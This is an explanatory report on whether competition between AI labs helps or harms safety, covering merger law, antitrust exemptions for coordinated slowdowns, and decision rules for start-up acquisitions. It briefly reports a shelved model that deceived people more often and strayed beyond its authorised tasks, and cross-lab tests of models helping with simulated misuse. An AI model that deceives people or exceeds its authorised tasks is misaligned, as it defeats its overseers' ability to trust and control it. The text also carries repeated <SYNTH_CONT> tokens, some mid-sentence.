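Staff can reward a lab for taking safety seriously by choosing to work there, but only if they have more than one lab to choose from. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. If the two labs had been one company, he would have had less power to object.

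Rivals can also find each other's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in many of the tests. A regulator can also compare labs. If one lab says a safeguard is impossible and another already uses it, the regulator knows the first lab is wrong. With a single lab, it would have to rely much more on what that lab told it.

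A single lab would also be a single point of failure, which can count for or against a merger. Suppose each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of a serious failure. The chance that at least one fails is about 27%, while the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Three labs are therefore much more dangerous than one if any failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but much safer if society can recover as long as one lab's systems still work. Real labs use similar methods and hire from each other, so their failures would not be independent, and both figures would be closer to the single lab's 10%.

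### Evidence from garages, hospitals and banks

Nobody can measure how the number of AI labs affects the chance of catastrophe, but researchers have studied competition and safety in other industries. Victor Bennett and three co-authors examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted to pass, other people breathed the fumes, and the state capped the price of a test, so garages competed by being lenient.

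Competition between English hospitals had opposite results in two periods. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from health authorities and family doctors. These buyers could bargain over price and see waiting times, but they couldn't see death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) compared hospitals with many and few competitors before and after this system began. They found that competition shortened waiting times but raised deaths after heart attacks. In effect, hospitals shortened waits at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

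From 2006, patients could choose their hospital, prices were fixed, and more information about quality was available. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) compared trends in heart-attack deaths in areas with more and less competition. After the reform, the death rate fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation higher. Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so the researchers used these deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality, an approach some health researchers have disputed.

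Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied banking in the nineteenth-century United States, where founding a national bank required $50,000 of capital in a town with up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. They compared towns close to the 6,000-person limit and found that banks lent more where entry was easier, which helped the local economy, but also took more risks and failed more often.

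Yet a market with few banks can still be competitive. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found fewer banking crises where a few banks held most of the assets. They also found that countries with rules restricting competition tended to have more fragile banking systems. Countries differ in many other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of American towns.

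These results conflict mainly because buyers differed in what they wanted and what they could observe. Competition improved safety when the people choosing wanted it and had some way to judge it. It reduced safety when customers benefited from lax standards, or when companies could cut safety without the buyer noticing. AI labs face both kinds of pressure. Customers soon notice an unreliable coding assistant, but they can't easily tell whether a lab tested a model thoroughly for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The race models are about this second kind of danger, which more closely resembles the case of the emissions tests.

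### What the labs have done under pressure

The labs' own safety policies suggest that competition matters to them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google said in February 2025 that its safety measures might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy at the time also allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train models without adequate safeguards, partly because competitors were pressing ahead.

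OpenAI's charter promises that if another careful project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). That would end a race without a merger, but OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether the condition was met.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Anthropic and Google were competing hard with OpenAI at the time, so competition doesn't always force a lab to release a model it thinks is unsafe.

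But customers don't want a deceptive model either, so shelving it may have been good business. OpenAI also had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November, so the delay did the company fairly little harm. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. Outsiders hear about some of the models that labs hold back, but seldom about those released after too little testing, so they can't work out how often labs put caution first. Even with a full record, they couldn't tell what the same labs would have done with fewer rivals.

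### Whether merger law can weigh safety

An authority can consider safety as part of quality. If two labs compete to offer hospitals the most reliable model, the authority can object to a merger because it would end that competition. If the labs reply that merging would combine their safety teams and computing power, they would normally have to show that customers would benefit and that the labs could not achieve the same benefit without merging. Joint testing might achieve much of that benefit, as the 2025 exercise showed.

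It is much harder to argue that a merger is good because it ends a dangerous race. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred its members from discussing prices with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would endanger the public by leading to cheap, careless work. The court accepted that competition might sometimes be harmful, but said that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception.

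That case was about an agreement between competitors rather than a merger. But in 1963, in a case about two Philadelphia banks, the court had also ruled that wider social or economic benefits could not justify an anticompetitive merger. An American lab that defended a merger by arguing that competition itself was dangerous would therefore probably lose in court, even if the race models were right. An agency could still decide not to sue to block the merger.

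British ministers can overrule the competition authority on a few public-interest grounds. In October 2008 they added financial stability to those grounds so that Lloyds could buy HBOS, a bank close to collapse. The OFT had warned that the deal could harm competition in current accounts, mortgages and small-business banking. The merger kept HBOS open, but HBOS's losses were so large that the government put about £20 billion into the combined bank and took a 43% stake. The government might have had to rescue HBOS anyway, but the deal shows that merging a weak company into a stronger one can spread the danger to the stronger one.

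Ministers could use national security in a similar way or, with Parliament's approval, create a new ground for AI safety. They would then need evidence that the merged lab would slow down or take more care. In the race models, labs do this automatically when they have fewer rivals, but a real lab might still face strong rivals abroad or investors who want faster growth.

### Slowing down together instead of merging

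An agreement between separate labs could reduce the pressure to race without ending competition over price and service. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed but said a pause would be very hard to enforce, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver to let labs coordinate on safety (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to help develop the tools for it, as Fudenberg and Koh report. The labs disagreed about the law, however. The Associated Press reported that Altman had said safety work need not wait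 for a waiver. It also reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

FTC chairman Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations together (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new companies out while the exemption let established ones cooperate. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

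European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said on 16 September that the Commission would bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down (Stanciuc 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). But the EU's competition chief said that competition between AI companies reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

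Ferguson is right that the labs have a commercial interest in the answer. The University of Chicago article quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that a firm may support common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up with rivals. But such rules can benefit the labs and still make everyone safer. Ferguson's objection would also apply with more force to a merger, which ends all competition between the merging firms, including on price.

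Much useful cooperation may need no exemption. Felstead lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety research, and common technical standards. These do not require labs to sell less or delay anything, though they could give competitors an excuse to exchange commercial secrets. The risk of an investigation may still deter lawful cooperation, especially since the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. One suggested answer was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

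A joint pause is legally riskier, because the labs would be agreeing to withhold better products from customers. After *Professional Engineers*, they could hardly defend it by arguing that competition was too dangerous. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, avoids this problem by setting no limit on speed. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but carries no penalties. Gan argues that the accord would therefore not slow the race, although the audits could make the race safer.

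If Congress did allow a joint slowdown, it could limit the exemption to research speed and safety, exclude any coordination on prices or customers, and set an end date. It could also let an outside body check how much computing power each lab was using, since a lab that secretly sped up would gain an advantage. Customers would still face a delay, which is more than four years under the strictest rule in Gan's model. Neither an American exemption nor an American merger would bind Chinese labs. But if the slowdown proved a mistake, the labs could go back to competing, whereas separating two merged labs would be very difficult.

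## Rules for deciding when the outcome cannot be predicted

Suppose an authority has investigated the cloud company's offer for the start-up with sixty researchers and still can't say whether the start-up would have become a major rival. It has to decide anyway, and it can make two mistakes. The table shows what each would cost society, in units of $100 million:

| | Start-up would have become a major rival | Start-up would not have |
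|---|---|---|
| Authority allows the purchase | 100 | 0 |
| Authority stops the purchase | 0 | 8 |

The 100 stands for the $10 billion that a successful start-up was worth to customers in the first version of this example. The 8 stands for what customers lose if the cloud company can't use the new training method in its own models.

If p is the chance that the start-up would have become a major rival, the average loss is 100 × p from allowing the purchase and 8 × (1 − p) from stopping it. The two are equal when p is 8/108, or about 7.4%, and stopping the purchase has the smaller average loss when p is higher.

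| Chance of a major rival | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 7.8 |
| 7.4% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 15% | 15 | 6.8 |
| 30% | 30 | 5.6 |

If the chance of harm is 15%, the deal is probably harmless, but the expected loss from allowing it is more than twice the expected loss from stopping it. If the experts' estimates run from 3% to 30%, the better choice depends on which expert is right. The experts may also be estimating different things. Ezrielev (2022) notes in *Uncertainty and Two Theories of Harm in Nascent Competitor Acquisitions* that a target could grow into a serious competitor by itself or in combination with another firm. An expert who considers only whether the target could do so by itself will give too low an estimate.

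### More likely than not

An authority that blocks deals only if harm is more likely than not would clear this one at a 3%, 15% or 30% probability of harm. The advantages of this rule are that companies can predict how it will apply, judges can review it, and officials can't block a purchase just because harm is remotely possible.

But the rule ignores the size of the loss, so it may produce few false clearances and those few can still do great harm. If an authority cleared ten deals like this one, each with a 15% chance of removing a major rival, the expected loss would be 150, compared with 68 if it stopped all ten. Hemphill's *Uncertain Harms* (2020) makes this criticism of both the British standard and the American test that the judge applied to Meta and Within.

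Hemphill also notes that the rule rewards a buyer for moving early. If the start-up's chance of success is 15% this year and would be 60% after two more years of good results, the cloud company could buy it now but not then. As explained earlier, the British standard is less lenient than this in practice.

### Expected harm

In 2019 a panel led by the economist Jason Furman proposed that the CMA replace its "balance of probabilities" test with a "balance of harms" test, which would weigh the size of each possible effect as well as its likelihood, as the calculation above does. *A question of balance* (2019), a response from the economics consultancy RBB, discusses the proposal. The CMA still uses the balance of probabilities in Phase 2.

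On these figures, an authority that balanced harms would stop the deal at 15%. But the figures are invented. If a major rival would be worth 40 to customers instead of 100, the average harm is 6 from allowing the deal and 6.8 from stopping it, so the authority should clear it. Nobody could show in court that 100 was right and 40 was wrong. The cloud company would hire economists who argued for 40, and its competitors would have reasons to argue for 100.

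An authority can reduce this problem by estimating the ratio between the two losses instead of the size of each. If the probability of losing a major rival is 15%, stopping the deal is better when that loss would do at least 5.7 times as much harm as losing the benefits of the purchase. The ratio is 2.3 at 30% and 32 at 3%. An official who can't estimate either loss in money may still be confident that losing the rival would be ten times as harmful. That is enough to justify stopping the deal at 15% or 30% but not at 3%, so it doesn't resolve a disagreement between an expert who believes 30% and one who believes 3%.

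Truth on the Market's *The Furman Report is a Flimsy Basis for a New UK Competition Policy* (2020) objects that killer acquisitions are rare even among drug companies and probably rarer in technology, so a stricter authority would mostly stop good deals. This would be persuasive if killer acquisitions were the only worry, but they don't include deals like Facebook's purchase of Instagram, so counting only them underestimates the share of harmful deals.

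### Smallest worst-case regret

Another rule needs no probabilities. It uses what economists call regret, which is how much worse off society is than if the authority had known the truth when it decided. The authority picks the choice with the smaller maximum regret. Allowing the deal could lead to a regret of 100 and stopping it to a regret of at most 8, so the authority stops it.

The rule would also stop the deal if the chance of a major rival were one in a million, which is absurd. The decision also depends on which outcomes the authority thinks of. Suppose someone points out that the start-up might run out of money if the deal is stopped, and that its method might then disappear, a loss of 120. Stopping the deal now has the larger maximum loss, so the authority has to allow it, although only the list of outcomes has changed.

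A more sensible version uses the range of the experts' estimates. If the truth is 3%, the average loss is 4.8 higher from stopping the deal than from allowing it. If the truth is 30%, it is 24.4 higher from allowing the deal. The authority stops the deal to avoid the larger of these regrets. In this example, the rule always gives the same answer as checking whether the midpoint of the range is above 7.4%. Here the midpoint is 16.5%. Only the lowest and highest estimates therefore affect the decision. If the highest were 10% instead of 30%, the midpoint would be 6.5% and the authority would allow the deal.

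### Waiting with the power to undo

The authority could also allow the purchase and reserve the right to reverse it. Hemphill and Wu (2020), in *Nascent Competitors*, favour using this power more often, because the buyer's motives and the deal's effects may become clearer with time.

When the chance of a major rival is 15%, allowing the deal causes an average loss of 15, while stopping it causes a loss of 6.8. Waiting is better than stopping the deal only if the authority expects to recover at least 55% of the loss later. The required share is 28% at a 10% chance and 81% at a 30% chance, so waiting works best when the chance of a major rival is low. These figures leave out the cost of the later investigation and the losses from breaking up some harmless mergers by mistake.

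Recovering 55% is difficult. If the harm builds up evenly over ten years and the authority waits three years, then spends three more in court, only 40% of the harm is still avoidable. The FTC sued over Facebook's purchase of Instagram more than eight years after the deal and lost at trial nearly five years later.

The best objection is that there may be nothing left to separate. Instagram kept its own name, app and users, but the sixty researchers would join other teams, and within a year their method would be part of models that hundreds of other people had worked on. The authority could order the cloud company to keep the team and its software apart, but that would delay the customer benefits that were the reason to allow the deal.

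### Hemphill and Wu on the companies most threatened

Hemphill and Wu, two American law professors, think authorities should lean towards acting when a dominant company buys a nascent competitor. They would prohibit conduct that harms competition if it could plausibly do much to help the dominant company keep its market power. The authority would not have to prove that the nascent competitor would probably have succeeded.

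This standard comes from the US government's case against Microsoft. In the 1990s Microsoft acted to weaken Netscape, which made a web browser. The browser didn't compete with Windows and might never have done so, but Bill Gates had written a memo describing it as part of a threat to Windows. In 2001 an appeals court ruled against Microsoft without requiring proof that Netscape would have become a successful rival.

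Hemphill's other example is that drug companies sometimes pay generic manufacturers to drop challenges to their patents. If a challenge has a 20% chance of success and an early generic would save patients $1 billion, the payment costs patients an expected $200 million. The US Supreme Court refused to ignore such harm just because the challenge would probably have failed.

Hemphill and Wu would discourage purchases of a start-up only by the company or few companies it most threatens, and they would look for evidence of a plan to prevent competition. That evidence might be a price far above what the start-up is otherwise worth, repeated purchases of young rivals, or the buyer's own documents. NYU Law's *Eating to Win*, for example, describes a Visa executive's drawing of Plaid as an island volcano with only its tip above the water.

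The *Microsoft* case supports them less than they suggest. Microsoft was trying to shut Netscape out, which did little for customers, whereas a buyer may improve a start-up's product or bring it to far more people. Each kind of evidence also has weaknesses. A buyer may pay a high price because it can make better use of the technology, and executives who know that lawyers will read their memos can stop writing them.

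Their rule would also be hard to apply in AI, because it may not be clear which company the start-up threatens most. A better way of training models would threaten every leading lab, and none of them has a lasting monopoly like Microsoft's in the 1990s. An authority could use the rule with much more confidence against Nvidia, which has a very large market share, than against the cloud company.

### Easterbrook on mistakes that last

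Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, argues that courts should err toward permitting a practice when they are unsure about it. If a court wrongly permits a monopoly, high prices will eventually attract new competitors and the harm will fade, but if it wrongly condemns a useful practice, other companies have to give it up too, and the precedent may last for decades. He also thinks most cooperation between companies is beneficial. He adds that a wrongly condemned practice could have cut the cost of every unit sold, while a monopoly does harm only to the extent that it reduces output.

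He illustrates the danger with tying, in which a company sells one product only to customers who also take another. Suppose 5% of such arrangements are harmful and courts err 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 arrangements, they would condemn 45 harmful ones and 95 beneficial ones. Most of the condemned arrangements would therefore be beneficial, just as most of the drug purchases flagged by a fairly accurate review in the earlier example were harmless.

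But the cost of each mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. With the costs in the worked deal, condemning the 45 harmful arrangements saves 4,500 and condemning the 95 beneficial ones costs 760. The courts would be wrong more than twice as often as they were right, but would still do much more good than harm. Easterbrook's conclusion follows only if wrongly stopping an arrangement costs at least about as much as wrongly allowing one.

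Easterbrook has reasons to think it does, and they would change the result for the worked deal. Suppose the 100 is a loss of 10 a year for ten years, but a new rival would appear after three years. The loss from allowing the deal is then only 30. Suppose also that stopping it would discourage two other useful purchases, which raises the loss from a mistaken prohibition from 8 to 24. Stopping the deal then becomes worthwhile when the chance of a major rival reaches 24/54, or about 44%, instead of 7.4%. That is close to "more likely than not". Easterbrook and Hemphill and Wu therefore disagree largely about how long each kind of mistake lasts and how many other companies it affects.

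Easterbrook wrote mainly about business practices. Condemning tying affects every company that uses it, whereas blocking a merger stops one deal, and companies can still propose similar ones. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, defends a modest reading of the argument, in which markets correct themselves imperfectly but the prospect of monopoly profits still attracts competitors. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, replies that arguments of this kind overstate how common and significant mistaken intervention is, and understate how common and significant mistaken leniency is.

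The cases in this report support different conclusions. TikTok brought new competition to Facebook and Instagram, but only six years after Facebook bought Instagram, and users may have lost a lot in the meantime. iRobot's bankruptcy shows that the effects of stopping a deal can be permanent. The supermarket evidence favours Baker's view of how often authorities wrongly intervene, since very few of the mergers that the American agencies challenged would have lowered prices. Easterbrook relied on the share prices of the merging companies' rivals, which should rise if investors expect a merger to push up prices throughout the industry. Share prices show what investors expected, which is weaker evidence than what customers later paid.

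### Whether the hope of a sale creates start-ups

Both sides need to know how stricter rules would affect companies that don't exist yet. Investors often recover their money by selling a start-up, so blocking sales could lead to fewer start-ups being founded. But a dominant company's purchases might also deter investors from funding start-ups close to its business, an area critics call its "kill zone".

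*Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (Phillips and Zhdanov, 2017) found that venture capital investment tended to follow takeover activity. Venture capital investment rose after countries passed laws that made takeovers easier and fell after American states made them harder. These legal changes make the finding better evidence than a simple correlation. But the laws affected takeovers in general, so the study doesn't show what would happen if only one or two dominant buyers were barred from making acquisitions.

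*Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) looked at nine large purchases of software companies by Google and Facebook. In the three years after a purchase, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by over 40% relative to the rest of the software industry. The paper suggests that customers who expect Google to buy a new app have less reason to switch to it, because they can wait until it becomes part of a Google service. The start-up then has fewer users, so Google can buy it for less, and investors are less keen to fund the next one.

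However, nine purchases are a small sample, and investors may have lost interest because those kinds of software were already mature. Prado and Bauer (2022) studied several hundred purchases by the five largest American technology companies and found that venture funding for similar start-ups rose afterwards, but only briefly.

Hemphill argues that his proposal would have little effect on investment because it would rule out only one or two buyers, and for a promising start-up "there are likely to be plenty of suitors". There probably would be other buyers, but they may offer less. In the earlier drug example, the established company would pay up to $300 million for a project that was worth $100 million to any other buyer. If one start-up in twenty could expect a $300 million offer, ruling out that buyer would cost founders and investors an average of $10 million per start-up.

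However, letting founders collect the extra $200 million is an expensive way to encourage research. The established company would have paid it to avoid competition and recovered the money from patients. Such a payment also rewards founders for threatening an established company, even if their product is not much better than what is already on sale.

The evidence is good enough to rule out a ban on selling start-ups, and *Analyzing Nascent Competitor Acquisitions Rationally* is right that presuming all such sales harmful would deter people from founding companies. But the evidence is much too weak to show that funding would collapse if the most dominant buyers were barred from buying start-ups. A cautious authority could count some lost funding as part of the cost of stopping a deal. In the worked deal, raising that cost from 8 to 12 moves the dividing line only from 7.4% to 10.7%.

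### The EU's innovation shield

The European Commission's new guidelines combine leniency for some buyers of start-ups with stricter treatment of others. The final version keeps the innovation shield for start-up deals. Slaughter and May's *New EC merger guidelines* (2026) sets out the conditions in the April draft, under which the Commission would "in principle" find no harm:

| Where the companies overlap | Conditions for the shield |
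|---|---|
| Nowhere, now or in the expected future | None |
| One company's research project and the other's existing business | Market share of no more than 40%, and at least three independent firms with comparable projects |
| Both companies' research projects | At least three independent firms with comparable projects |
| Their general ability to do research | Combined share of no more than 25% in that field of research and in the industry's research as a whole |
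| One company's research project and a closely related market | Share of no more than 40% in the related market |

For a company that buys a start-up and is neither the largest in the market nor a gatekeeper, the draft relaxed the conditions in the rows with a 40% limit. Lawyers disagree about what this means for market leaders and gatekeepers. *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (Baeten, Batchelor and colleagues, 2026) says that gatekeepers can't use the shield at all. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"* says the draft lets a gatekeeper or market leader use the shield if it meets the ordinary conditions.

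Amazon, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, are all gatekeepers, so the distinction matters for the example deal. Even on the generous reading, the cloud company would have to find three independent firms with projects about as promising as the start-up's. If experts can't agree whether the start-up has a 3% or a 30% chance of becoming a major rival, they are unlikely to agree on which other projects are comparable.

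The shield should lead authorities to block fewer harmless deals and, probably more often, spare smaller buyers a long investigation. But it makes authorities more likely to approve a harmful deal when the second-largest company in a market buys a start-up that would have overtaken both it and the leader. Under the draft, a company with 42% of the market could use the shield if a competitor had 45%, even if no comparable start-up remained.

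Wolters Kluwer also points out that the exception doesn't cover deals in which both companies have only research projects, although such early deals may do the most to help a smaller company catch up. It adds that excluding gatekeepers could protect other large companies, because gatekeepers often use acquisitions to enter each other's markets.

The final guidelines also explain how the Commission will weigh benefits to innovation that take longer to appear, according to EUbusiness. This is fair, since the harm from losing a start-up may also take years to appear, but it gives the buyer another uncertain number to dispute. If the cloud company persuaded the Commission that stopping the deal in the worked example would cost 20 instead of 8, the expected cost of stopping it at a 15% chance would be 17, and the Commission would have to clear it.

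*Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, by the consumer advocates Barbini and Renié (2026), argues that EU mergers have on average led to less innovation and higher profit margins. If that is right, the Commission should be slow to accept promises of future innovation. But an average for all mergers is weak evidence about purchases of start-ups by smaller companies, which are the main deals the shield makes easier.

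### The Booking ruling

The April draft introduced a separate concern for dominant buyers, called entrenchment. The Commission could object if a dominant company gained control of assets that would make it harder for others to enter its market or grow there. The Commission would not have to show that the target would have become a rival.

On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court accepted a similar argument when it upheld the Commission's 2023 decision to block Booking from buying eTraveli, a Swedish online flight agency. *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026) explains the ruling. Booking had 60% to 70% of the European market for hotel bookings through online travel agencies, but it wasn't dominant in flights. The Commission argued that people often book a flight first, so owning eTraveli would let Booking sell them hotel rooms and increase its lead over competitors.

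The purchase might have raised Booking's share of hotel bookings by only "a few tenths of a per cent". The court held that this could still be a significant harm, because the deal "would sustain" a market where competition was already weak. Schrepel checked 1,015 judgments of the EU courts and found no earlier one in which a court had said this.

The court noted that hotel booking has strong network effects and that Booking was far ahead of its competitors, so even a small gain could make its lead harder to challenge. It also noted that flights were one of the few ways to find hotel customers that Booking did not already dominate. An appeal was still possible in mid-September, when Schrepel wrote.

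If the ruling stands, it will reduce false clearances of purchases by dominant companies, and authorities will have to guess less often what a small target might become. It will also increase false prohibitions, because almost any useful purchase makes a strong company a little stronger. In this case, some travellers would have liked to book a flight and a hotel in one place. The CMA had cleared the same deal in 2022, so competent officials can disagree about it.

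The ruling may not help much with AI labs. A travel site attracts more hotels as it attracts more travellers, but a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person when another person uses it. Cloud services and app stores are closer to the Booking case, since developers want to be where the customers are. The Commission could apply the ruling more easily to the cloud company's main business than to its AI models, but it would still have to explain how sixty researchers and a training method made that business harder to challenge.

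### Making companies report large hiring deals

None of these rules helps if the authority never hears about the deal. American law doesn't clearly require companies to report deals like Nvidia's with Groq. A new rule could require a report when a company pays a start-up more than a set amount and hires most of its technical staff within a year.

The amount could be set at $535.5 million, the higher of the two American reporting thresholds described earlier. Such a rule could have covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's deals with Character.AI and Windsurf, and Nvidia's deals with Groq and Poolside, depending on how it counted the staff. Amazon's deal with Adept would have fallen below that amount. Companies would have to report very few ordinary licences, because most don't come with a team.

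The worked deal shows why a report can be valuable even if the authority usually clears the deal. Suppose the authority starts with an estimate of 15%, and an investigation will move it to either 3% or 30%. For the two results to average 15%, the estimate must fall to 3% in five cases out of nine. The authority then allows the deal at 3%, at an expected cost of $300 million, and stops it at 30%, at an expected cost of $560 million. The average is about $420 million per deal, compared with $680 million if it stopped every such deal without investigating and $1.5 billion if it never found out about them. Investigating therefore saves about $260 million per deal compared with stopping them all, which is far more than an investigation costs.

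Compulsory reporting would reduce false clearances, especially those that happen because no authority reviewed the deal. It would increase false prohibitions a little, mostly through delay. Researchers who have to wait months for permission to change jobs may accept offers elsewhere, and a start-up that needs the money may fail before the review ends. Companies would also try to stay outside the rule, for example by hiring slightly less than half the team. Drug companies with overlapping projects appear to have similarly kept their purchases just below the American reporting threshold.

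### Fixing a date to look again

An authority could also clear a deal and announce that it will review the deal again after, say, three and six years. Unlike an open-ended power to sue, this would let the authority decide in advance what to measure and require the companies to keep the records it needs. In the worked example, it could record how many independent labs were competing, whether the cloud company had used the training method, and how many of the sixty researchers had left.

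The law would have to change in most places. The European Commission can revoke a clearance only in narrow circumstances, such as when the companies gave it incorrect information. American agencies can challenge old deals, but under the reasoning in the Meta case, the FTC would still have to prove that the company has a monopoly now.

Scheduled re-examination would limit how long a false clearance lasts, provided that the businesses could still be separated. It would also create a risk of late false prohibition. If the start-up's method succeeded inside the cloud company, officials might conclude that the start-up would have succeeded alone and break up a merger that had helped customers. The prospect of a forced sale could also lead a cautious buyer to put off investing in the team until after the last review, or a cynical one to mix the team with its own staff quickly so that no one could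 separate them.

Re-examining a deal could be useful even if the authority had no power to break up the company. If the authority had published its forecast when it cleared the deal, outsiders could check the parts that don't depend on what an independent start-up would have done, such as whether other labs would catch up and whether the buyer would use the technology it bought.
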